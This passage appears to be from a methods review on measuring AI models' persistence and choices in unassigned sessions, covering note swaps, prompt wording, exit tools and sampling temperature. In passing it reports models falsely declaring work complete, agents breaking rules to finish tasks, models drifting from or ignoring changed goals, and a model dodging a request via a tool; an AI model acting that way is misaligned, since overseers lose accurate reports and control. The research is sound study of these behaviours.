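1. Model A starts an activity in a free session, writes notes and reaches a fixed point, such as the fifth rule of a new game. The program ends the session there.
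2. Model B does the same with the same activity, up to the same point.
3. Model A then begins new free sessions, each with a blank context, a menu of other activities and an exit option. The folder contains its own notes, Model B's notes or no notes.
4. A coder who doesn't know the condition records whether the model takes up the unfinished game from the sixth rule.

The opening prompt should mention the folder but not suggest continuing anything in it. Both sets of notes should be about the same length and format, and should list what is finished and what isn't. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes later sessions in which the model saw earlier progress and declared the whole job done. In this test, that would look like a decision not to resume.

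If the activity leaves files as well as notes, a game file alone could prompt resumption in the "no notes" group. The experimenter can account for this by giving Model A files from its own session or from Model B's, each with or without the matching notes.

Suppose Model A resumes the game in 70% of sessions with its own notes, 65% with Model B's notes and 10% with none (all figures are invented). Having notes raises the resumption rate by at least 55 percentage points, and having its own notes rather than Model B's adds 5. With 100 independent sessions in each condition, the 95% interval for the authorship difference runs from about −8 to 18 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. The interval for the difference between Model B's notes and no notes runs from about 44 to 66 points. Nearly all of the increase in resumption would therefore be due to having notes, and very little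 to the model's attachment to its own project.

To test whether the model is generally inclined to invent games, the experimenter could give it notes on several unfinished activities by the same author and see which ones it takes up.

The small difference in authorship also needs checking, because Model A may simply write better notes. Models differ greatly in how well they take notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two Claude models after 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game. Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, which recorded what characters said and included two near-duplicates about caterpillars. Opus 4.6 had 10 organised files, including a list of lessons from its own failures. A model that received the Sonnet notes might fail to resume just because it couldn't tell where the work had stopped.

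The solution is to run the swap in both directions:

| Model in the new session | Its own notes | The other model's notes | No notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 65% | 10% |
| Model B | 50% | 55% | 10% |

In this invented table, Model A gains 5 points from having its own notes and Model B loses 5, so the average advantage of own notes is zero. Model A's notes lead to more resumption whichever model reads them, so the 5 points in the original comparison reflect the quality of the notes.

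A larger difference would need another control. If the resumption rates were 70% with the model's own notes and 25% with Model B's, the model might be more likely to resume its own work, or its own phrasing might be easier for it to use. As in the interruption test, the experimenter can separate these explanations by changing only the line in the notes that names their author. In a blank context, that line and the style of the notes are the model's only information about who wrote them.

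### Existing tests with inherited work

Several studies have given models another model's unfinished work, but always on assigned tasks. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) is the closest to the notes swap. KC and Budathoki interrupted a coding agent running on the open model Qwen, kept its edited files, and had a new agent finish the job with varying amounts of information about the earlier work. Summary notes reduced the median number of logged actions and results from 99 to 53 when the new agent was also Qwen, from 49 to 33 when it was Gemma, and from 175 to 123 when it was Devstral. The notes therefore made resumption easier for other models as well as the one that wrote them, but every agent was told to finish, so the study can't show whether any would have done so without being told.

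Another model's history can also hurt performance. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through programming tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol took over from the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, it closed 36% of the gap between the two models' success rates with the full history and 84% with only the edited files. When Luna took over from Sol, the history helped. Luna kept 79% of Sol's advantage with the full history and 53% with only the files. The Claude models showed the same reversal. Swapping notes between models of very different ability could therefore produce a large authorship effect that is unrelated to attachment.

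Inherited text can even change which goal a model pursues. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. On their own, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to the profit goal for 30 steps. When they took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted towards low-emission stocks, they generally continued the drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the profit goal.

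In another test from the same study, the model itself sought profit for 15 steps before the system prompt was changed to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept seeking profit. The new instructions didn't require this, so it would be counted as persistence in a simple tally. But both models could still see the 15 steps of profit-seeking in their context, and Qwen3-235B had continued another model's behaviour just as readily. A history full of one kind of action may be enough to produce more of it, regardless of which model took those actions.

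## How prompt wording changes the measurements

The experimenter's wording can prolong an activity, just as earlier text in the context can. Every free session starts with an invitation, and most also include a list of options, a description of the exit option and re-prompts. Each of these can lengthen or shorten the behaviour being measured.

### The opening invitation

Prompts that sound equally open can differ in what they require. In sessions with tools, Wang and colleagues offered free time for "any topic, any style, any length", which allowed the model to do very little. Their essay prompt began "Write about anything you want", so the model could choose the topic but had to write. Szeider told models that the program would call them again immediately after each response, which gave them little reason to look for a stopping point.

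Tagliabue and Dung compared three prompts that invited a model to choose a topic before they built their four virtual rooms. They sent each prompt 100 times to each of three Claude models, in separate calls at a temperature of 1.0. One prompt was "Please feel free to talk about anything you want, any topic you like." The other two asked "What would you most like to talk about or work on", followed by either "if you could select anything" or "if given complete freedom". Claude 3.5 Haiku then extracted five keywords from each reply. The table shows the three most frequent keywords and the number of times each was mentioned.

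| Model | "any topic you like" | "most like", "select anything" | "most like", "complete freedom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | communication 53, AI 29, interaction 26 | consciousness 80, experience 55, understanding 50 | consciousness 79, understanding 63, experience 42 |
| Claude Opus 4 | liminal 31, spaces 29, transitional 27 | consciousness 74, understanding 66, creativity 61 | understanding 84, consciousness 49, creativity 42 |
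| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | evolution 55, communication 44, language 32 | AI 78, creativity 49, technology 42 | creativity 44, language 40, AI 39 |

All three models changed topics when the prompt said "most like" instead of "like". For Sonnet 4, mentions of consciousness rose from 25 to 80. Opus 4 moved from liminal spaces (in-between places) to consciousness, which had not been among its top ten keywords. Some of that shift may be a change in vocabulary, since Tagliabue and Dung note that Opus 4 often hinted at such ideas through nature metaphors.

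Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 kept the same top three keywords across the two "most like" questions. Sonnet 3.7 didn't, and its mentions of AI fell by half. When the researchers tried the ending "if given 500 tokens to do so", Sonnet 3.7's answers closely matched its answers to "select anything", which suggests that the phrase "complete freedom" had changed its answers. Keyword counts can shift even when the ranking is stable. Opus 4's mentions of consciousness dropped from 74 to 49, and if each reply mentioned the keyword at most once, the 95% interval for that drop is about 12 to 38.

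The invitations differ in more than the word "most". "Feel free to talk" invites the model to start on a topic, while the other two ask about its preferences, so a model can answer by describing what it would like to do. Those two also add "work on". The experiment therefore can't show how much of the shift came from "most".

These were single replies, so they don't show how long a model would stay with its topic. But some topics have a natural end and others don't, so an invitation that changes the topic may also change how long the model stays with it. Tagliabue and Dung reduced their dependence on any one wording by taking the top two keywords from each invitation when they wrote the messages for the room that matched a model's interests.

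### Sentences about effort and reward

An experimenter may also add a sentence about whether an activity is worthwhile. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested such sentences on five models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 1,305 small tasks, including coding, creative writing and counting to a billion. The models rated their motivation for each task from 0 to 100 and did the task in a separate session. They then gave another rating with the finished answer in view. GPT-4o judged the answers for effort and quality.

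Reported motivation correlated only weakly with answer length, with an average correlation of 0.18 for ratings before the task and 0.30 for ratings after it. Motivation therefore accounted for about 3% to 9% of the variation in length. The correlation may be higher after the task partly because a model can base its rating on the length of the answer it has just written. A limit of 1,000 tokens cut off the longest answers, which probably weakened the correlation. Still, neither measure can replace the other, as is also true of questionnaires and behaviour in people.

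The researchers then put one of ten prefixes before each task. One described the task as meaningless. Another described it as futile, saying it was probably too hard and there was "no point in trying hard". Both reduced effort, quality and length in all five models. The eight encouraging or threatening prefixes raised reported motivation but had mixed effects on behaviour. Some models put in more effort, while others changed little. Of these prefixes, a threat of losing money had the most consistent effect, lengthening answers in every model.

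When models had to choose between two tasks, three of the prefixes could also be attached to one of the tasks. The table shows how often models chose the task with the prefix.

| Prefix on one task | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% | 51% |
| $1,000 reward | 81% | 68% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 95% (Mistral 7B) |
| Punishment | 62% | 43% (GPT-4o) | 79% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Futility | 13% | 1% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 25% (GPT-4o) |

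The threat of punishment made GPT-4o slightly less likely to choose the task and Llama 3.1 8B much more likely. A sentence whose effect seems obvious can therefore have opposite effects on two models.

Nahum and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that framing changes motivation, which in turn changes behaviour. A simpler explanation fits the futility prefix equally well, which is that a model may treat "no point in trying hard" as an instruction to do less. Both explanations imply that a neutral invitation should not comment on the value of the activity or the model's chances of success. The effects may differ in size in current models, which are much more capable than these five.

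### The list and order of options

A menu can influence a choice through the order of its items. In the choice experiments in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues showed models two options in random order and estimated the effect of position separately from the appeal of each option. Their model is equivalent to this formula:

odds of choosing the first option = 10^((s₁ − s₂ + α)/400)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the model's preference scores for the first and second options, and α is its position bias, which favours the first option when positive and the second when negative. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

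The strongest position bias was in Llama 3.3 70B, with an α of 964 when choosing between professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark. That multiplies the odds of choosing the first task by about 257, so if two tasks were equally attractive, the model would choose the first 99.6% of the time. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second option by about 40 to 1. The bias could also change direction within one model. Llama 3.1 8B favoured the first professional task by about 11 to 1 but slightly favoured the second of two short Quora-style questions.

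Models that can reason before replying were less affected. On the professional tasks, their bias averaged 101 points in either direction (odds of about 1.8 to 1), compared with 417 points (about 11 to 1) for the others. But gpt-oss-120b, which always reasons, still favoured the first task by about 7 to 1.

Randomising the order prevents a position bias from favouring one activity, but a strong bias can still hide a real preference. Suppose a model would choose crosswords over sorting 75% of the time if position had no effect. With the 257-fold bias, it would choose crosswords 99.9% of the time when they came first and 1.2% when they came second. The average is about 50.5%, which looks like indifference. With a 1.8-fold bias, the average would be about 73%, close to the true figure. Researchers should therefore report the results for each position as well as the average.

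Item position can also distort measures of persistence when a menu reappears after every step. A model that always chose the top item would never switch activities if the order stayed fixed, but it would switch about three-quarters of the time if the program shuffled four activities at each step. Researchers can test for this effect by running some sessions with a fixed menu and others with a shuffled one. If activities last much longer with the fixed menu, position accounts for some of the apparent persistence.

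The list should also leave out totals, because when Tagliabue and Dung told Claude Sonnet 3.7 how many letters were available in their rooms, the model treated the number as an instruction to read them all.

### The description of the exit option

The wording of an exit option determines what the model is choosing when it leaves. Ensign and colleagues gave models a tool to "switch to a new interaction" with their context cleared. They avoided "end the conversation" because they thought it might discourage models from leaving. When they tested a version that said "end this chat", exits became more frequent for some models and methods, so their guess was at least partly wrong.

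Researchers let models leave a conversation by calling a tool, writing a set phrase or answering an inserted question. They tried 11 wordings of the tool description, 11 of the instruction for the phrase and nine of the question. Some wordings replaced switching with "terminate this instance" or "disconnect from this user", and others removed the explanation of why the option existed. The wording changed how often models left, but they left largely the same kinds of conversation. Whether a model had a tool, a phrase or a question did affect which conversations it left. Moving the question into the system prompt produced another pattern, which the researchers could not explain.

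If this also holds for free sessions, a new tool description should be more likely to change a finding that a model leaves after 12 turns than a finding that it leaves sorting sooner than crosswords. Changing the type of exit could alter both findings.

The order of the answers to the inserted question could matter more than anything else. On 59 neutral prompts, Hermes 3 Llama 3.2 3B chose to leave 59% of the time when leaving was listed first and 11% when continuing was. This was an extreme case, as the model left almost every kind of conversation unusually often. A fixed correction for order would not work, because the direction of the bias in Qwen 2.5 7B reversed when the researchers shortened the reasons for leaving.

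The tool's description also has to match what the tool does. Ensign and colleagues truthfully told models that using the tool would not affect the current conversation. Qwen 2.5 7B sometimes called it 5 to 15 times anyway before it stopped and answered the user. In a free session, the tool should work on the first call, and its description should make that clear.

As a control, researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B an unrelated tool that produced a random word, and the model sometimes used it to avoid answering a request. Researchers who add a harmless tool as a control should check how the model uses it.

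The conditions a prompt places on leaving can also affect how long a model stays. Claude Opus 4 had a similar tool for ending conversations, which Anthropic's instructions allowed it to use only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the conversation. This may be sensible in a product, but a long session under such a rule would be weak evidence of persistence. The word "done" in Wang and colleagues' prompt suits a model that has finished something, but it doesn't make as clear that the model may stop halfway. A more neutral description would be "Ends the session. You can use this at any time, for any reason or none."

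### The re-prompt

The best evidence on re-prompts comes from assigned work. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could not complete without breaking a rule. In the first condition, the session ended when the agent stopped. In the second, the program responded to each stop with a notice saying only that the message was automatic and did not come from the user. In the third, the opening prompt told the agent to see the task through, and up to six re-prompts told it to "keep going until you have finished the requested task". The table gives the medians per run.

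| Condition | Tool calls | Turns | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session ends when the agent stops | 22 | 18 | 5,700 |
| Bare notice after each stop | 24 | 25 | 6,800 |
| Instructions to finish and to keep going | 41 | 40 | 16,000 |

The bare notice added seven turns but only two tool calls, so many of the extra turns probably contained little work. A study that uses re-prompts should report tool calls as well as turns, because re-prompts may inflate a score based on turns alone.

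Telling agents to finish had a much larger effect, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from the re-prompts, because the opening instructions changed too. Lee and colleagues found that on half of the tasks where an agent broke the rule only in this third condition, it did so before receiving any re-prompt, so the opening instructions clearly mattered.

The instructions also changed the ranking of the models. Without them, Muse Glimmer 30B made a median of 34 tool calls and GLM 5.3 made 30. With them, the medians rose to 53 for Muse Glimmer and 65 for GLM 5.3. A researcher who tested only one condition could conclude that either model works longer, depending on which condition they chose.

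In free sessions, "continue", "what next?" and an empty message probably have different effects, although no published study seems to compare them directly. "Continue" implies that something is under way, so it favours the current activity and lengthens unbroken runs. If nothing is under way, it may only produce filler. In a transcript from *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), a model responds to repeated requests to continue by saying again, in nearly the same words, that it is ready to help.

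A model can respond to "What next?" by starting a new activity, so this re-prompt is likely to increase switching. A model trained as an assistant may instead list suggestions for the user without doing anything. Researchers who use "What next?" could therefore find many short activities where they would have found a single long one with "continue".

An empty message contains no task, so the model may ask what the user wants or try to guess. The closest evidence is an example in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), where a small Nvidia model received a string of odd characters with no clear question. It wrote that it should ask for clarification, then analysed the string for another 19,498 tokens until it reached the length limit. One example can't show how common this is, and odd characters give a model more to analyse than an empty message does.

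In Szeider's loop, the re-prompt was the model's own closing note, so the wording differed in every run. A note that ended with a plan could also act as an instruction to carry it out.

A bare notice like the one in *Unfinished-Bench* is probably the best default. It added little work, and unlike an empty message, it explains why the model is receiving another turn. The opening prompt should describe the notice, as Lee and colleagues did. Researchers should also run some sessions with "continue" and others with "what next?" to see how much the wording changes the results.

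### When a change of wording changes the question

Two wordings are equivalent if they give the model the same options, permissions and consequences. For example, "You have no assigned task" and "Nobody has given you a task" are equivalent. Any difference between their results is nuisance variation, so it makes sense to average over it.

Other wording changes alter the choice the model is given. Tagliabue and Dung point out that "most like" makes the model rank topics, while "like" doesn't. Ending a chat is also different from terminating an instance of the model, and a model could reasonably accept one and avoid the other. Averaging across such wordings would combine answers to different questions, so their results belong in separate rows.

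The phrases "if you could select anything" and "if given complete freedom" offer the same choice, but the word "freedom" may bring particular topics to mind. Tagliabue and Dung included both versions partly to check for this. The difference in results was large for Sonnet 3.7, but since the options are the same, it is best treated as a nuisance effect of the wording.

Ensign and colleagues argue that a preference can matter even if it is sensitive to wording, because people's preferences also change with the wording of a question. This is a fair reply to the claim that a model has no preferences at all. But a single exit rate is still unreliable if reversing the order of the answers changes it as much as it did for Hermes 3.

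### A procedure for varying the wording

The following procedure measures how much the wording matters. The numbers are suggestions.

1. Write about ten versions of the opening invitation with the same meaning. Ask people who don't know the hypothesis to check that all of them offer the same options and impose the same limits.
2. Run the same number of sessions with each version, in random order, and randomise the order of any menu.
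3. Do the same for the exit description and the re-prompt, and combine the versions at random. With ten versions of each part and 200 sessions, every version appears in 20 sessions.
4. Add a few invitations that lean towards stopping, such as "It is fine to do nothing", and a few that lean towards continuing, such as "There is plenty of time to explore". Leave these out of the main average.
5. Report the result for each wording and the spread between wordings, and publish the full text of each one.

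Reporting the exact prompts is already becoming standard. The reporting checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes them, because small changes in wording, format or the order of examples can substantially affect the output.

Random combinations are efficient, but researchers can learn little from them about how particular versions interact. Qwen 2.5 7B's order bias reversed when the wording changed, so interactions occur. If one combination looks unusual, the researcher should test it in a separate set of sessions.

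The spread needs careful interpretation because small groups vary by chance. In an invented example, each of ten invitations appears in 20 sessions, and the researcher records the share of sessions that last more than ten turns. The shares are 30%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 50%, 55%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 80%, with an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points.

If every invitation had the same true rate of 52%, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.52 × 0.48 / 20), or about 11.2 points. The highest and lowest of the ten shares would typically be about 34 points apart. Most of the 50-point gap in this example could therefore be chance. Subtracting the variances gives an estimate of the real spread between wordings:

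√(15.5² − 11.2²) ≈ 10.7 points

A report could then state that 52% of sessions lasted more than ten turns, with an estimated standard deviation between wordings of about 11 percentage points. The standard deviation estimate is rough because ten wordings are a small sample, no matter how many sessions use each one.

Researchers comparing models should give every model the same prompt wordings so that they can compare results one wording at a time. If Model A lasts longer than Model B under nine of ten wordings, the ranking doesn't depend on a lucky choice of prompt. A split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would occur only about 2% of the time if each model were equally likely to last longer under any given wording.

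The leaning invitations test how easily a suggestion changes the result. A model that works for 30 turns after "There is plenty of time to explore" may be acting on the hint. If it also works for 30 turns after "It is fine to do nothing", the hint to explore can't be the reason. If it stops after two turns with the second invitation, the 30-turn score mostly measures its response to the first.

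## How temperature and random sampling change the measurements

Even with the same prompt wording, sessions differ because the model samples tokens at random. Temperature affects both how long a model continues and how much its sessions vary.

### Temperature and the choice to stop

Before each draw, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula that *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) states as:

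P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The lower the temperature, the wider the gaps between scores. If one token scores 2 points more than another, it is e² (about 7.4) times as likely at T = 1 and e⁴ (about 55) times as likely at T = 0.5. The name "temperature" comes from a similar formula in statistical mechanics, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains. The formula doesn't work at T = 0, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

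Now suppose that each turn ends in a choice between stopping and continuing, and that continuing scores m points more than stopping. With only two options, the formula reduces to:

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + e^(m/T))

If this probability is the same at every turn, the mean session length is its reciprocal, 1 + e^(m/T) turns. The table also includes a case where the margin m shrinks during the session.

| Margin in favour of continuing | Mean turns at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 0.2 |
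|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at every turn | 8.4 | 56 | 22,000 |
| 1 at every turn | 3.7 | 8.4 | 149 |
| 0 at every turn | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 at every turn | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 at first, then 0.25 less each turn | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.0 |

With a constant margin of 2, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 makes the average session more than 2,600 times as long, although the model's scores haven't changed. When the margin is negative, lowering the temperature shortens the session because stopping is the more likely choice.

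The huge numbers depend on a constant margin. If the margin shrinks, perhaps because the work is nearly finished, a low-temperature session tends to last until about the point where stopping becomes more likely than continuing. In the last row, that happens after nine turns, and the same change of temperature only doubles the mean length. A single turn with a strongly negative margin, such as the end of a chapter, has a similar effect, because most low-temperature sessions that reach it end there.

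Temperature can therefore change which of two models has longer sessions. At T = 1, a model with a constant margin of 1 has shorter sessions than the model in the last row (3.7 turns against 4.6), but at T = 0.2 its sessions are far longer (149 turns against 9.0).

A low temperature can also make a turn limit less informative. Suppose a study stops every session at ten turns. At T = 1, about 4% of sessions would still be running at the limit for a model with a margin of 1, and 28% for a model with a margin of 2. At T = 0.2, the shares would be 93% and nearly 100%, so the two models would look almost the same.

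This calculation assumes that one token settles the choice, but a model may reach it over several sentences of reasoning. Temperature also affects every other token the model writes, and that text can change the margin at the next turn. The table therefore indicates the direction of the effect and how large it could be, but it can't be used to convert results from one temperature to another.

Many services offer a second setting, top_p, which limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. This can remove the option to stop. With a margin of 2 at T = 0.5, continuing has a probability of 98.2%. If top_p is 0.95, continuing alone exceeds that share, so the software never draws "stop" and the session runs until it reaches its limit.

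### How sessions from one prompt drift apart

Small differences between sessions appear early. If two matching sessions have a 99% chance of drawing the same next token at each step, about 37% of such pairs still match after 100 tokens, and fewer than 1% after 500. Most of these differences only affect the wording, but a different word can lead to a different action, and the result of that action becomes part of the model's context.

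Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. At a temperature of 1.0, two runs of DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for such work, typically first differed at the fifth token when given the same problem. Two runs of Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning before one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

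In a free session, an early difference like this can determine what the model does. One session may begin with a search about ants and another with a search about eclipses. Each context then fills with material on its own subject, which makes the model more likely to stay on that subject.

Agents vary more when a request is vaguer. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks at a temperature of 1.0. Runs of the same task mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The inputs the agents gave the tools, such as search terms, were less similar, at 0.69. On deliberately vague requests, such as help in preparing for the next day's meetings, similarity was 0.79 for the tools and 0.52 for the inputs. When runs diverged, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time.

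A free session is vaguer than any of these requests, so its details should vary even more. Those details also matter more in a free session. Two sessions that both begin with a web search look alike in a tool log, but their search terms may be about different topics.

The length of a run also varies. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench problems at a temperature of 0.5. The standard deviation of the number of steps was 17.7% of the mean for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. Free sessions may well vary more, because they lack the natural end that an assigned goal gave these runs.

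Researchers can find out where the variation arises by continuing saved transcripts several times, as in the interruption test, but from just after the model has started an activity. If continuations of the same transcript last about equally long, but those of different transcripts don't, most of the variation comes from what happened before the save, including the choice of activity. If continuations of the same transcript vary widely in length, the model's tendency to stay with the activity only loosely determines how long it continues.

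### Why temperature zero is no remedy

A temperature of zero removes the randomness, but it also removes the evidence of how close each choice was. Suppose one model has a 45% chance of stopping at each turn at T = 1, and another has a 1% chance. Their sessions last about 2 and 100 turns on average. If those T = 1 probabilities stayed the same at every turn, neither model would ever stop at temperature zero, because continuing would always be the more likely choice.

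Repeated runs also add little information, because 50 identical runs amount to one observation. Their agreement comes from the sampling setting and doesn't show that the model strongly favours the activity.

In practice, hosted models vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He, traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but adding 0.1 after the subtraction gives 0.1. Servers process users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The model's token scores therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is, and when two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores highest.

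Horace He asked Qwen3-235B to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When He used software whose results don't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds instead of 26. The software is useful for reproducing a particular transcript exactly, but the 1,000 identical texts don't show what else the model might have written.

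*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several types of hardware and batch sizes and found that changing them significantly shifted token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affected those near 0 or 1. These shifts are therefore most likely to affect whether a model stops or continues when the two are about equally likely. The study also found that the shifts can change the text at temperatures above zero, although random sampling causes much more of the variation there.

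Such small differences can change the results of agent evaluations. In the coding study, two DeepSWE-preview runs typically first differed at token 5, and temperature zero delayed this only to token 56. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each setup ten times on all 500 problems, and each setup's best and worst success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The spread was no smaller at temperature zero than at the developers' recommended temperatures.

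Temperature zero can also make a model worse at its tasks. In one of the two agent programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2, another coding model, scored about 64% in the same program at both 0.2 and zero. In a free session, lower skill could shorten an activity, or the model could start repeating itself, which can look like persistence.

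A model's behaviour can change between runs even when its average result stays the same. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested agents that place medical orders and found that their actions could change between runs while their benchmark score did not. Similarly, a persistence study could find a median of 12 turns in each of two batches of sessions, even though the model did quite different things in each batch.

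### Settings in the published studies

The main studies of free behaviour used very different temperatures. Szeider set GPT-5 and Grok 4 to 0, o3 to 0.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.15 and the two Claude models to 0.2. Wang and colleagues set all 20 models to 1.0, and Tagliabue and Dung used 1.0 for their opening questions and their room sessions.

Temperature matters when a study reports that a model did the same kind of thing in every run. Suppose a model first chooses between two projects, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1. At T = 0.2, the same scores give 88% and 12%. The chance that the model would choose the same project in all of three runs is 28% at T = 1 and 69% at T = 0.2. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote about its own nature in all three of Szeider's runs, but those runs used a temperature of 0.2, so they are only modest evidence that it would do so as reliably at 1.0.

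The room sessions could vary more. In the condition without costs or rewards, Claude Sonnet 4 spent an average of 55% of its reading on the room that matched its stated interests, but the share was as high as 77% in some sessions and only 30% to 35% in others. This doesn't show that Sonnet 4 has less stable interests than Opus 4.1, because both the temperatures and the measures were different. Szeider sorted whole runs into three broad patterns, which can stay the same while the details change, whereas the percentage depends on every letter the model reads.

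Tagliabue and Dung also gave four models a well-being questionnaire, once at temperature zero and 20 times at 0.7. All four scored lower on average at 0.7, and they call the change significant. The evidence is limited because each model had only one run at zero. In three of the four models, that run was within about 1.1 standard deviations of the average at 0.7, so it would not have stood out among the 20 runs at that temperature. All four differences would also be in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

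Using the same temperature for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because models differ in how widely their scores are spread. Tagliabue and Dung chose a temperature of 0.7 for the questionnaire partly because the Claude models responded little to small changes in temperature, while Hermes 3, an open model, could produce faulty text at higher temperatures.

### Models that ignore or fix the temperature

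A published temperature may not be the one the model used. Yagubyan notes that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 has no temperature setting. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that GPT-5 mini supports only the default value of 1. According to a help page from Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, the older GPT-5 models and GPT-5 Pro don't accept the setting, and GPT-5.1 and later models accept it only when their reasoning effort is "none".

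Recent Claude models have similar restrictions. A user's post titled *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, instead ignores the setting for Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5. It warns that such a request will still succeed, so a researcher's log would show a temperature that had no effect.

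A model may accept a temperature setting without applying it. When Mehta first ran Gemini 3 Pro at temperature 0.7 through a cloud service, more than 99% of the runs had identical sequences of actions. The runs began to vary only after Mehta set top_p to 0.95.

This affects how to read Szeider's results, because he used OpenRouter for all six models. If the service dropped the temperature of 0 for GPT-5, those runs used the default of 1. Their agreement would then be stronger evidence of a stable tendency than agreement at 0. The same may be true of o3, which belongs to the same line of reasoning models as o1. Grok 4, also set to 0, produced a different pattern in each of its three runs. OpenRouter may have ignored that setting too, or the operator's replies may have helped small differences grow over ten cycles.

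Mehta's comparison of temperatures raises the same question. It used 20 questions with five runs each, and the table gives the average number of different action sequences across the five runs.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

As expected, Claude and Gemini showed no variation at a temperature of zero and more at higher temperatures. GPT-5's variation hardly changed with temperature, so the setting may have had no effect. Llama varied a good deal even at zero, so a temperature of zero does not have the same effect on every model and service.

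Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0, which mostly avoided the problem of services ignoring the setting. If a model's default is also 1.0, it samples at the same temperature whether the service applies the setting or ignores it.

Before a study, researchers can check whether the temperature setting works by asking the model for a random number between 1 and 1,000, 50 times at the lowest temperature and 50 times at the default. If the answers are just as varied at both, the setting probably isn't working. They should repeat the test for every combination of model and service, because the setting can have a different effect on the same model depending on the service used to access it.

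### Which temperatures to use

Researchers should measure the main result at the provider's default temperature, often 1.0, because many people use models at that setting and some models allow no other. Where the model allows it, they should repeat the measurement at two lower temperatures, such as 0.7 and 0.4, with the same prompts and turn limit. Temperature zero is useful for checking that the software works, but researchers should not use it for the main result. They should report the top_p value and leave it at its default unless the test above shows a problem.

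Session lengths at different temperatures belong in separate rows. An average over 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 would depend on which temperatures the researcher included, and it would not describe any setting that people use.

Researchers should write down what counts as a robust result before they collect the data. Under one reasonable rule, a difference between two models or two activities is robust if it has the same direction at every temperature tested and its 95% interval at the default temperature excludes zero. Researchers need enough sessions for that interval to be useful.

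In this invented example, Model A passes the first part of the rule against Model B but not against Model C.

| Median turns on the first activity | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 21 | 14 | 9 |
| Model B | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Model C | 11 | 11 | 10 |

Model A lasts longer than Model B at all three temperatures, by varying amounts. Model A also lasts longer than Model C at low temperature but not at high temperature, so neither of those two should be called more persistent. Model C's sessions have nearly the same length at every temperature, which suggests that they end because of something in the work, such as finishing a product. Model A's sessions get steadily shorter as the temperature rises, which fits a preference for continuing that random draws can easily interrupt. The transcripts should show whether Model C usually stops at a natural end point and Model A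 partway through its work.

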